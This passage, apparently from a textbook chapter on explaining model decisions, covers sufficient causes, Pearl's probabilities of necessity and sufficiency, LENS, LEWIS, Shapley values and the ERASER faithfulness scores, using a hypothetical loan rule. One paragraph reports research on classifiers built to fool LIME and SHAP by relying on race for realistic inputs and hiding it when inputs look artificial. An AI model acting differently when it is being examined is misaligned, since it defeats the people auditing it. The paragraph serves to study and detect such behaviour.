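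At least 5 people in every 100,000 would get cancer that year with both exposures but not with either alone, or at least 6 if the exposures never prevent it. The 6 is a minimum because, as the table shows, it is the number of people who need both exposures minus the number for whom either would be enough. If either exposure is enough for nobody, exactly 6 people need both, as in the simplest set of pies described earlier. The rates would also allow 2 people for whom either is enough, and then 8 would need both.

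Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, explains why a study's data don't determine exactly how common an interaction is. A pie can contain an exposure, contain its absence or not involve it, so two exposures allow nine kinds of pie, but a study provides only four risks, one for each combination of exposures. Researchers can test for an interaction and set limits on its frequency, but they need further assumptions to calculate it.

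A negative result doesn't rule out interaction. If 6 people would get cancer only with both exposures and another 6 would get it with either one, the two groups would cancel out in the less demanding test.

### What the tests assume

Both tests require the risks that the same population would have under each combination of exposures. In practice, researchers compare different people, which works only if there is no confounding or they can adjust for it. This means that among people with the same measured characteristics, the exposures they actually had must be unrelated to what would happen to them under any given combination.

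Suppose smokers who drink also eat much worse than everyone else, and diet alone accounts for 6 of their 12 cases. With a comparable diet, their rate would be 6, so the more demanding test would give 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 and the other would give 0. The apparent interaction would have come entirely from the difference in diet.

The assumption that an exposure never prevents the disease is also strong, because it has to hold for every individual, not just on average. VanderWeele and Richardson showed how much can depend on it when they extended the tests to three causes and applied them to a study of bladder cancer, with 215 patients and 191 people without the disease. The causes were smoking and two gene variants. If none of the three ever prevents bladder cancer, all three share a pie if any one of three quantities is positive. The estimates were 1.2, 2.9 and 3.0, in multiples of the risk for people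 with none of the causes. Without the assumption, the test uses a fourth quantity, which they estimated at −1.0. All four confidence intervals included zero, so they could not confidently conclude that there was an interaction even under the most favourable assumption.

### Three mechanisms of death

Better data would close the gap between observations and potential outcomes, but not the gap between potential outcomes and mechanisms. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, illustrate this with two poisons:

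| Poison taken | How the person dies | Minimal sufficient causes present |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Heart failure | {first poison} |
| Only the second | Respiratory failure | {second poison} |
| Both | Failure of the nervous system | {first poison} and {second poison} |

When someone takes both poisons, the poisons interact and attack the nervous system. There are therefore three mechanisms. Heart failure requires the first poison and the absence of the second, respiratory failure requires the second and the absence of the first, and nervous system failure requires both.

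Each of these three sets of conditions guarantees death, but none is minimal. The first poison is enough to kill whether or not the person takes the second, so "the absence of the second poison" is superfluous. In the set containing both poisons, either one is superfluous. Removing everything that isn't needed to guarantee death leaves only {first poison} and {second poison}, and neither matches any of the three mechanisms.

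The result is most misleading for someone who took both poisons. The minimal sets make the death look overdetermined, as if two separate pies had been complete, when in fact there was one mechanism that needed both poisons. A doctor who read {first poison} as an account of how the person died would expect to find heart failure. A minimal set can therefore be correct about what was enough for an outcome and still be wrong about how it came about.

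Even knowing every potential outcome wouldn't tell us the mechanism. The same people would die whether the two poisons stopped the heart and the lungs independently or the first always killed before the second could take effect. VanderWeele and Robins note that sets of pies like these predict the same deaths, and that we need some knowledge of the biology to choose between them.

The tests for a sufficient cause interaction also miss the poisons' interaction. Either poison alone is fatal, so nobody has the pattern that the tests detect, and two separate pies fit all the potential outcomes.

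We could recover the mechanism by describing the outcome more precisely. If the outcome is death from failure of the nervous system, both poisons are necessary, and together they form a minimal sufficient cause. But to use that description, we would need an autopsy, which is evidence about what happened inside the body.

Even a genuine sufficient cause interaction may not correspond to the mechanism we would expect. VanderWeele and Richardson imagine a protein that the body makes if a person inherits a certain gene variant from both parents or from neither, and a trait that appears exactly when the protein is present. The trait appears with two copies of the variant but not with one, so the copies interact by the definition above. Yet no mechanism works only when both copies are present, because the same protein also produces the trait in people who have neither.

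In another of their examples, the body makes two proteins that each block the same trait. One gene variant stops production of the first protein, and another stops production of the second. The trait appears only in people with both variants, even though each variant only removes an obstacle and the two don't combine to produce anything.

### Querying a model

Someone who studies a model can close the gap between observations and potential outcomes directly. We can give the lender's model the same applicant with a higher income, a lower debt or both, and record each output. No potential outcome has to stay missing. There is no confounding either, because we set the inputs ourselves and change nothing else about the applicant. (This holds for questions about the model, not for questions about what would happen to a real applicant who earned more.)

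We can learn everything about the original loan rule's behaviour from sixteen queries. A model with many features has too many possible inputs to try them all, but we can still check any particular one.

We can also choose the background against which we test for an interaction by changing an applicant's other features, whereas an epidemiologist can't change a patient's medical history. The refusal of the applicant with all four features is overdetermined. If we give her a clean payment record, the model refuses her when she has both a low income and high debt, and approves her when she has only one of them. Any set of pies that fits the model's outputs must therefore include at least one pie that contains both low income and high debt.

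The gap between potential outcomes and mechanisms remains. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a low income or a recent missed payment. It could use either of two programs:

- **Two rules:** refuse anyone with a low income; refuse anyone with a missed payment.
- **Three rules:** refuse anyone whose only problem is a low income; refuse anyone whose only problem is a missed payment; refuse anyone who has both problems.

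The two programs give the same output for every applicant, so no query can distinguish them. For an applicant with both problems, the minimal sufficient sets are {low income} and {missed payment} under either program. These sets match the rules in the two-rule program, but in the three-rule program the refusal came from a rule that requires both features, just as the death from both poisons came from a mechanism that requires both.

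The difference matters if someone edits the program. Suppose a developer deletes the rules that apply to a low income alone and to a missed payment alone. The two-rule program will now approve an applicant with both problems, while the three-rule program will still refuse her. A developer who relied on the minimal sets would not have known there was a third rule to delete.

### Faithful to behaviour or to mechanism

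"Faithful" can therefore mean two things. An explanation is faithful to a model's behaviour if it correctly represents how the output depends on the input. It is faithful to the model's mechanism if it correctly represents the steps that produced the output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) draws a similar distinction, which it credits to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and uses "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose steps match the model's own.

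Many researchers test faithfulness through behaviour, although Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the model's true reasoning process, which sounds like a demand for faithfulness to mechanism. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its test shows observers the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and compares how well they predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Shanklin and colleagues likewise formally compare only faithfulness criteria that leave the model fixed and compare its responses to different inputs. They set aside tests that alter the model, such as removing features and retraining it.

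Some researchers have deliberately chosen behaviour as the standard. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) examines methods that score each input feature's contribution to the output. It proposes that two networks with the same output for every input should always receive the same scores, however differently they compute it, because scores should not depend on unimportant details of a network's implementation. It criticises two existing methods for breaking this rule.

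This requirement is sensible if the explanation is for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. But any method that satisfies it must give identical explanations for the two-rule and three-rule programs, so a developer can't tell from the explanation which program the lender is using.

Scientists who use models to study the world face another version of this problem. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers two models that both reproduce a natural phenomenon perfectly, though only one has an internal structure that matches the phenomenon's. Both models score the same on reliability and faithfulness, because neither measure takes the phenomenon's structure into account. A scientist who concluded from these scores that each model worked in the same way as the phenomenon would have equally good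 evidence in both cases but be right about only one.

Behaviour can still rule mechanisms out. If a lender says that its program refuses everyone with a low income, a single approval of a low-income applicant shows that the program has no such rule. An explanation is inaccurate if the mechanism it describes would have produced different outputs from those observed. If the outputs match, the explanation may be accurate, or it may describe a different mechanism that produces the same outputs.

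We need evidence from inside the model to choose between mechanisms that give the same outputs, and even that may leave several candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

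## Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

The previous sections treated a set of features as either guaranteeing an output or not, but many outputs don't fit this scheme. Suppose a lender's model outputs a 37.2% risk of default instead of a yes or no. If every feature shifts the figure a little, only the complete set of features guarantees exactly 37.2%, and an explanation that cites every feature is no help. Even for a yes-or-no output, a strict guarantee may require most of the input, because it has to hold for every combination of the other features, however unusual. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an ideal explanation as a minimal set that is both necessary and sufficient, but concedes that this is impractical for most realistic models.

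We can relax the definitions by allowing small changes in the output, or by measuring how often the output stays the same. Most work does the second, treating sufficiency and necessity as probabilities.

### Pearl's two probabilities

In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl (1999) proposed two measures that later researchers have treated as standard. Let *X* record whether a factor is present and *Y* whether the outcome occurs. *Y*₁ is what the outcome would be with the factor, and *Y*₀ what it would be without it.

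- Probability of necessity: *P*(*Y*₀ = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1). Among cases with both the factor and the outcome, how often would removing the factor have prevented the outcome?
- Probability of sufficiency: *P*(*Y*₁ = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0). Among cases with neither, how often would adding the factor have produced the outcome?

The probability of necessity is a graded but-for test, and it can differ enormously from the probability of sufficiency. In the hypothetical data on head and neck cancer, drinkers had a yearly rate of 12 per 100,000 if they smoked and 3 if they didn't. If there is no confounding and smoking never prevents cancer, smoking's probability of necessity among drinkers is (12 − 3)/12, or 75%. Its probability of sufficiency is (12 − 3)/(100,000 − 3), or about 0.009%. A drinker who smoked and got cancer would probably not have got it without smoking, but smoking would have caused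 cancer in very few of the drinkers who neither smoked nor got cancer.

The 75% is also smoking's attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to that name in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) because the figure measures attribution only under the two assumptions just stated. If smoking might sometimes prevent cancer, the probability of necessity could be anything from 75% to 100%. Courts have often held someone responsible for an exposure only if it more than doubled the risk. According to Tian and Pearl, this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not", since a doubled risk ensures that the probability of necessity is at least 50%, but the probability may also be that high when the risk increases by less.

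*Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends these limits to causes and effects with more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect each other.

Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both sufficiency and necessity. A shot from 1,000 metres away has little chance of killing anyone, so its sufficiency is low, but if it does kill someone, we still want to blame the shooter. If we looked only at necessity, we would have to explain a house fire by the oxygen in the room.

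*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) works through the fire example. The fire starts only if someone strikes a match and there is oxygen, so each is fully necessary. The match's probability of sufficiency is roughly the probability that there is oxygen, which is nearly 1, while the oxygen's is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is small. A causal pie shows the match and the oxygen as equal slices, so it doesn't explain why we name the match as the cause. The probability of sufficiency does, but it depends on how common each slice is, and that dependence made a rare gene look stronger than a common diet in the earlier example.

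Even a perfect experiment may not reveal these probabilities. Suppose oxygen is present in half of all rooms, and people strike matches in exactly those rooms. If we struck a match in every room, half the rooms would burn. But striking a match would never have started a fire in the rooms that had none, because those rooms had no oxygen.

For the loan rule, we can find both probabilities by counting. The lender refuses anyone with low income (A) and high debt (B), or with a missed payment (C) and a short credit history (D). If each feature is independently present half the time, the sixteen possible kinds of applicant are equally common. Eight kinds have low income, and the lender refuses five of them. Three of those five would have been approved with an adequate income, so low income's probability of necessity is 3/5. Of the eight kinds without low income, the lender approves six. Three of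 those six would have been refused with a low income, so low income's probability of sufficiency is 1/2.

Like an attributable fraction, the 3/5 describes a group. For the applicant with all four features, the probability is 0.

### Sufficiency as precision, necessity as recall

Watson and colleagues instead define the sufficiency of a set of features as the probability of the output given those features, and its necessity as the probability of those features given the output. They compare sufficiency to a classifier's precision and necessity to its recall. If we used low income to predict refusal, precision would be the share of our predicted refusals that were correct, and recall would be the share of actual refusals that we predicted.

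With the sixteen applicants equally common, the values are:

| Stated evidence | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 5/7 |
| A and B | 1 | 4/7 |
| A and B, or C and D | 1 | 1 |

Low income and high debt together guarantee refusal but cover only four of the seven refusals. Low income alone covers five of the seven but does not always lead to refusal. The last row, a complete list of the pies, scores perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity.

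A rarer feature shows the difference from Pearl's definition of necessity more clearly. A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants and refuses anyone with an undischarged bankruptcy. Twenty are bankrupt, and a tenth of all applicants, bankrupt or not, have another problem that is enough for refusal. The lender refuses the 20 bankrupt applicants and 98 others. On Pearl's definition, bankruptcy's necessity is 90%, because 18 of the 20 would have got their loans if they had not been bankrupt. On Watson and colleagues' definition, it is 20/118, or 17%, because most of the refused applicants were not bankrupt.

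Both figures are right. Pearl's definition measures how often a bankrupt applicant's refusal depended on the bankruptcy. The other measures how close bankruptcy comes to being part of every refusal, as contaminated water is part of every case of cholera. Watson and colleagues argue that Pearl's "necessity" is a second kind of sufficiency, because it measures how far the absence of the factor is enough for the opposite outcome. They also argue that Pearl has no equivalent of their measure. An applicant who wants to know whether she was refused because of the bankruptcy still needs Pearl's version.

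Under either definition, the numbers depend on the population, as attributable fractions do. If 90% of applicants have high debt instead of 50%, the sufficiency of low income rises from 0.625 to 0.925 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25).

Watson and colleagues cite Mackie and the papers on sufficient causes that VanderWeele wrote with Robins and with Richardson. They say that such work is generally limited to yes-or-no systems with convenient properties, and one of their aims is a practical method without those restrictions.

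### Searching with a threshold

Their method is called LENS, short for Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency. The user supplies the model, the candidate sets of features, an order of preference among them (usually smaller sets first), and a source of values for whatever the explanation leaves out. The user also picks a threshold, τ. LENS then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of inputs in which some features keep their original values and the rest take values from other data.
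2. Take the candidates in order of preference. Skip any candidate that only adds features to a set that has already passed.
3. For each remaining candidate, estimate how often the output stays the same when those features keep their original values. Keep the candidate if this share reaches τ. With a limited sample, a statistical test decides whether it does.
4. Report all the sets that passed, along with their cumulative necessity, which is the share of cases with this output that at least one of them covers.

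With τ at 0.9 and every feature equally common, LENS would return {A, B} and {C, D} for the applicant with all four features, because single features reach only 0.625 and mismatched pairs such as {A, C} reach 0.75. If τ were 0.7, all six pairs would pass. If τ stayed at 0.9 but 90% of applicants had high debt, low income alone would pass at 0.925, and LENS would report {A} and {C, D}, skipping {A, B} because it contains A. This is fine for predicting what the lender does with typical applicants. But a developer would not learn that low income has its effect only in combination with high debt, because high debt is so common that low income passes the threshold without it being listed.

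Watson and colleagues compared LENS with several popular methods, including SHAP, a program that estimates each feature's Shapley value. On German credit data and a collection of emails, they compared SHAP's top one to nine features with the best LENS set of the same size. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size, as expected, because LENS chose its sets by that measure and SHAP didn't. Still, the result shows that the highest-scoring features may not be the set that best preserves the output.

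The comparison with Anchors is fairer, since Anchors also looks for conditions that preserve the output with a chosen probability. On 100 inputs from the German credit data, Anchors missed the 0.9 probability threshold for 14%, while LENS always met it. Anchors also returns only one explanation, while LENS returns all the minimal ones.

They also tried both methods on a small text model that had wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. The model labelled the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive, so if they had replaced words with it, keeping none of the original words would have looked sufficient for a positive label. They replaced words with "plate" instead. Using LENS, they found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them made the label negative.

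LENS can also search for changes that would reverse an output. For 50 people in a dataset on income, it found less demanding changes than a rival method, DiCE, in the vast majority of cases. DiCE might give the explanation "because you are not 91 and retired". LENS would cite age and occupation and give the least demanding change to them that reverses the output.

Its main limitation is that it goes through every subset of features. It could handle the emails only because Watson and colleagues divided each one into about ten parts to use as features, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They consider having so few features an advantage, since people struggle with long explanations.

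### Scores for individual decisions

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, apply Pearl's probabilities directly. Their system, LEWIS, computes a necessity score for people who were approved and a sufficiency score for people who were refused. In their loan example, Irrfan was approved and has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, so he would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his history had been worse. Maeve was refused and has a sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of the loan, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had asked for money to buy furniture.

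LEWIS can also score sets of features. For the applicant with all four features, each single improvement would score 0, but an adequate income together with a clean payment record would score 1. To recommend what a person should do, LEWIS looks for the easiest set of changes whose sufficiency score passes a threshold, which is a graded version of looking for a contrastive set.

LEWIS needs records of past decisions and a diagram of which features affect which others, but not the exact equations. These generally give only a range for each score. The range shrinks to a single number if raising a feature's value never turns an approval into a refusal and the diagram shows which other features to adjust for. The diagram also lets LEWIS score a feature the model doesn't use. Galhotra and colleagues mention a retailer that set online prices by how close customers lived to a competitor's store.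 The algorithm didn't use income, but people on lower incomes lived farther away and so paid more.

Mothilal and colleagues used graded necessity and sufficiency to examine feature scores from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input. For 200 inputs from each of three datasets, they took the three features each method ranked highest and tried to reverse the output by changing only one of them. On the German credit data, no top-three feature scored above 50% for necessity, and many scored below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the output almost every time.

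That comparison is lopsided because it sets one feature against seventeen of the dataset's 20. The necessity score also depends on how many different reversals the researchers ask for, up to eight per input, and a feature with only a few possible values can't supply eight. But even changing all three top features together failed for some inputs when they asked for more than one reversal. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the datasets, which is less surprising, since few models have a single feature that settles the output regardless of the others.

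The choice of method matters more when a model has more features. For a model that predicted hospital admissions from over 200 features, DiCE ranked triage features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features.

### One number per feature

Shapley values, which came up earlier as a way to divide credit between genes and diet, are the best-known scores of this kind. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the lender refuses an applicant who has only the features in *S*, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of feature *j*, out of *n* features, is

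φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The second bracket is 1 when adding *j* to *S* changes the decision to refusal.

With four features, the first bracket equals 1/12 whenever *S* has one or two members. We can now compare the loan rule with two others, for an applicant who has all four features:

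| The lender refuses applicants with | Sets that A tips to refusal | Shapley value of A | What the applicant must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | {B}, {B, C}, {B, D} | 3/12 | One feature from each pair |
| A and C, or B and D | {C}, {B, C}, {C, D} | 3/12 | One feature from each pair |
| Any two features | {B}, {C}, {D} | 3/12 | Any three features |

By symmetry, all four features get 1/4 under all three rules. The applicant therefore can't learn from the scores which features belong together or how many she has to fix. If she had an adequate income and low debt, she would be refused under the first rule but get the loan under the second.

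Programs such as SHAP usually draw values for the missing features from data, which makes *v*(*S*) a probability. Watson and colleagues prove that this probability equals their measure of sufficiency, and that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that feature to *S* raises it.

This averaging can give a score to a feature that no minimal sufficient set contains. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment, each of which occurs half the time. An applicant has a low income and a clean payment record. Her low income guarantees refusal, so {low income} is the only minimal sufficient set. Yet her payment record gets a Shapley value of −1/8, because a clean record lowers the probability of refusal when income is unknown. This score is useful for finding which features usually count in an applicant's favour, but her record did not help guarantee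 this refusal.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, avoid the problem by building scores from the minimal sufficient sets themselves. They propose three:

- The Holler-Packel index is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts these sets, but a set of two features contributes 1/2, a set of three contributes 1/3, and so on.
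- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed the first two indices independently in 2023. For the original loan rule, each feature scores 1, 1/2 and 1/2 on the three indices. If any two features are enough, each feature belongs to three pairs and scores 3, 3/2 and 1/2. The first two indices distinguish these rules, but none of the three distinguishes "A with B, or C with D" from "A with C, or B with D", because a single number per feature doesn't show which features are paired.

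Biradar and colleagues also prove that scores of this kind can't always add up to 1 if they meet some modest requirements. These include that a feature in no minimal sufficient set scores 0, and that a feature's score depends only on the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. For example, if {1} is the only minimal sufficient set, all other features score 0, so feature 1 must score 1 for the total to be 1. Likewise, if {2} is the only one, feature 2 must score 1. If {1} and {2} are both minimal sufficient sets, each feature belongs to the same set as before, so each still scores 1 and the total is 2. The total is too high here because either feature is sufficient on its own, whereas the attributable fractions in epidemiology exceeded 100% because some cases needed two causes at once.

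They tested the indices on classifiers designed to deceive LIME and SHAP, which query a model with many unrealistic inputs. These classifiers used only race to judge realistic criminal records, but switched to harmless features when an input looked artificial. In one version of the attack, LIME never ranked race among its top three features, while the three indices ranked it first for 84% to 92% of people. In another version, SHAP ranked race first for 42% of people, while the indices did so for 87% to 95%. However, the responsibility index allows ties, and it put each of two harmless features first for about 60% of people, so a user would not always have seen race stand out.

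### Sets between sufficient and necessary

An alternative to scoring features one by one is to look for a set that does well on both counts. Bharti et al. allow the output to be any number. They call a set sufficient if keeping it, and averaging over the other features, brings the output within a small margin ε of the original. They call a set necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of the baseline, which is the model's average output when it knows nothing about the input. A weight α then sets how much each requirement counts:

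α × (distance from the original output with only the set) + (1 − α) × (distance from the baseline without the set)

At α = 1 the search cares only about sufficiency, and at α = 0 only about necessity.

A sufficient set and a necessary set often have to share a feature. Bharti et al. prove that they must if the margin ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and if at least one of the sets keeps its property when we add more features to it.

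The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sufficient set and the necessary set share no features, and the sufficient set stays sufficient as it grows. We can then add features to it until it contains everything outside the necessary set. The output is within ε of the original output because the set is sufficient, and within ε of the baseline output because the necessary set is missing. The original and baseline outputs are therefore at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the first condition. A similar argument applies if the necessary set instead stays necessary as it grows. This result is a graded analogue of the earlier one that every sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive set.

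The second condition matters when features can cancel each other. Suppose a lender refuses people with low incomes unless they have a guarantor who isn't bankrupt. An applicant has a low income and a bankrupt guarantor. Let the reference values be an adequate income, no guarantor and no bankruptcy. Keeping only the low income leads to refusal, so the low income is sufficient. Removing only the bankruptcy leads to approval, so the bankruptcy is necessary. The sufficient set and the necessary set share no features. Adding the guarantor to the low income turns the refusal into an approval, so the low income doesn't stay sufficient as its set grows.

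For the original loan rule with harmless reference values, {A, B} is sufficient, {A, C} is necessary, and they share A. Their union, {A, B, C}, is both sufficient and necessary. Bharti et al. show more generally that if both sets keep their properties as they grow, some set meets both requirements and is at least as large as the larger of the two, but smaller than the sum of their sizes.

Overdetermination occurs naturally in brain scans, because one patient can have several haemorrhages and one may be enough for the model's prediction. In the scans that Bharti et al. examined, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might conclude that the model had missed the other haemorrhages.

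They also compared existing explanation methods on 20 scans and 100 photographs of smiling people. Many found small sufficient sets, but only those that searched directly for necessary sets found any. In the photographs, the sufficient set was the smile. The necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes, because a program that fills in missing parts of a face could otherwise infer the smile from them.

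A set is "necessary" here if covering it returns the model's output to its value for the average image, which may not change the model's answer. In one scan, covering the necessary set reduced the output to about 0.64. If the model reports a haemorrhage whenever its output is above one half, it would still have reported one.

### Five features out of ten

The loan rule is easy to explain by listing its pies because it has only two. Suppose a lender checks ten features and refuses anyone who has at least five. If an applicant has all ten, any five of them form a minimal sufficient set for refusal, so there are 252 such sets. She must fix six features to get the loan, so there are 210 minimal contrastive sets.

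Accepting less than a guarantee makes each set smaller but still leaves a long list. If every feature is independently present half the time, the figures are:

| Features we keep | Share of such applicants refused | Number of sets of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10 |
| 2 | 86% | 45 |
| 3 | 94% | 120 |
| 4 | 98% | 210 |
| 5 | 100% | 252 |

With a threshold of 0.9, LENS would return 120 sets of three features. Shapley values give a compact summary, with 1/10 for each feature, but they would be the same if the lender refused people with any two of the ten features, or only those with all ten.

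The sentence "the lender refuses anyone with at least five of these ten" gives the same information as the list of 252 sets, but pies can express "at least five" only by showing every combination. If some features counted for more than others, ten weights and a cut-off would still describe the rule, while the list of pies might be just as long and harder to summarise. Many credit scores add up points in this way, and each unit of a typical neural network adds up weighted inputs before passing on a result.

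## Keeping and deleting text: the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

Nobody can list every causal pie for a model that reads film reviews several hundred words long. So researchers who work with text usually take the stated evidence a method has already produced and apply the two tests we used on the loan applicant's features, running the model once with only the stated evidence and once with only the rest of the text.

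DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two runs into a pair of scores that researchers still use widely.

### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing methods. It combines seven existing datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. One task is to decide whether a film review is positive. Another is to decide whether a medical trial report found that a treatment increased an outcome, reduced it or made no significant difference. The average text has 16 tokens (words or parts of words) in one dataset and 4,761 in another.

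The annotators had often marked enough text to justify the answer, but not all the text that supported it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark all the supporting text in some or all of the test data for three of the datasets. Doctors did the marking for the medical trials.

Comparing a method's stated evidence with these human markings measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark has two other scores:

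sufficiency score = *p*(full text) − *p*(stated evidence only)

comprehensiveness score = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the stated evidence)

Here *p* is the model's confidence in the class it predicted from the full text. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. It is 85% confident when given only the words "a wonderful film", and 30% confident when given only the rest of the review. The sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.60.

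A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the model lost little or no confidence when it was given only the evidence. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model lost much of its confidence when the evidence was deleted. Either score can be negative, because a model sometimes becomes more confident when it is given less text.

Many explanation methods give every word an importance number instead of picking out a set of words. To score these methods, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens by importance and treated the top of the ranking as the stated evidence. Because any single cutoff is arbitrary, including the average length of the human markings, their main results average each score over cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

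They tested methods on models built from BERT, an early language model from Google, or, for the longest texts, from even older components. LIME had the best average on both scores in six of the seven datasets. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word at one stage of its processing, agreed best with the human markings in five of the seven. When the task was checking claims against Wikipedia, deleting the words with the highest attention weights lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words and 0.212 for LIME's words. These models are long out of date, but the results illustrate that the most plausible evidence can do badly on a test of faithfulness.

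DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two scores to models that first select a snippet of text and then predict from that snippet alone. They regarded such models as faithful by design. The design guarantees that the prediction used nothing outside the snippet, but it doesn't show which words in the snippet were needed for the prediction or why the model selected that snippet.

### Scoring the loan refusal

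We can apply both scores to the applicant who has a low income (A), high debt (B), a missed payment (C) and a short credit history (D). The model's confidence in refusal is 1 when it refuses and 0 when it approves, and we delete a feature by setting it to its harmless value. Suppose the applicant has also moved house recently, which the lender's rule does not use.

| Stated evidence | Sufficiency score (0 is ideal) | Comprehensiveness score (1 is ideal) |
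|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D and the house move | 0 | 1 |

The sufficiency score tests whether the stated evidence contains at least one complete pie. The comprehensiveness score tests whether the evidence includes part of every pie, so that removing it leaves none complete. A and B get the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score, while A and C get the reverse.

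Neither score tests whether the evidence is minimal or includes every cause. A, B and C together are ideal on both scores, but they omit D, which is as much a part of the second pie as C is. All four features plus the house move are also ideal on both, although the house move had nothing to do with the refusal. For the same reason, an explanation that cites the entire text can do well on both scores, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*.

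When an explanation ranks the features, averaging over several lengths partly corrects for this. If we rank the five features in the order A, B, C, D, house move and average each score over the top one to five features, the sufficiency score is 1/5 and the comprehensiveness score is 3/5. Putting the house move first instead worsens both scores to 2/5.

But averaging doesn't settle how to rank the features that matter. For the four features in the rule, the averages over the top one to four are:

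| Ranking | Average sufficiency score | Average comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A, C, B, D | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The ranking that completes a pair first is better on sufficiency, and the ranking that alternates between the pairs is better on comprehensiveness. An explanation method designed to improve average sufficiency will therefore tend to order the features differently from one designed to improve average comprehensiveness.

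### Evidence that people choose

Carton and colleagues applied the scores to evidence that people had marked. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and four kinds of model. The most accurate was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They subtracted the sufficiency score from 1, so that a higher score is better, and counted negative differences as zero.

The human evidence often scored poorly. Its average comprehensiveness with RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, its sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with at least one much simpler model, so the same evidence can look less faithful with a better model.

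Some of the low scores reflect gaps in the annotators' markings. In one Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Keeping only the marked insult fully preserved the model's confidence (sufficiency 1.0), but deleting it had almost no effect (comprehensiveness 0.001), as we would expect if each insult was a complete pie. In another example, the annotator didn't mark the title of the album that a claim was about, and sufficiency was 0.005.

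Other low scores reflect the model. In one task, the model must decide whether two sentences contradict each other. An annotator had marked "sits" in a sentence about a man on a couch and "laying" in the other sentence. A person can see the contradiction from those two words, but the model couldn't detect it, and the sufficiency score was 0.002. Carton and colleagues class this as a failure of the metric, but the score may be right as a test of faithfulness, because the two words were not enough for this model.

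They also found a problem with outputs that a model gives by default. The comment "makes sense. have a good one." contains no insult, so the annotator marked nothing as evidence. The model also predicts "no attack" for an empty text. The empty evidence therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971, which looks excellent, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measured how much confidence the model loses when it sees no text at all. They then expressed each score relative to that loss:

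normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the evidence − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of the evidence / comprehensiveness of the full text

Normalised sufficiency is 0 for evidence that is no better than an empty text and 1 for evidence that preserves all the model's confidence. By this measure, the evidence for "no attack" was barely better than an empty text. In one dataset, normalising also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the model's defaults had caused it. Similar differences remained in two other datasets.

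Even for a single kind of model, the scores depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept fluctuating. Carton and colleagues warn that these fluctuations could determine which of two explanation methods scores better when the two are close.

### Dropping words from the evidence

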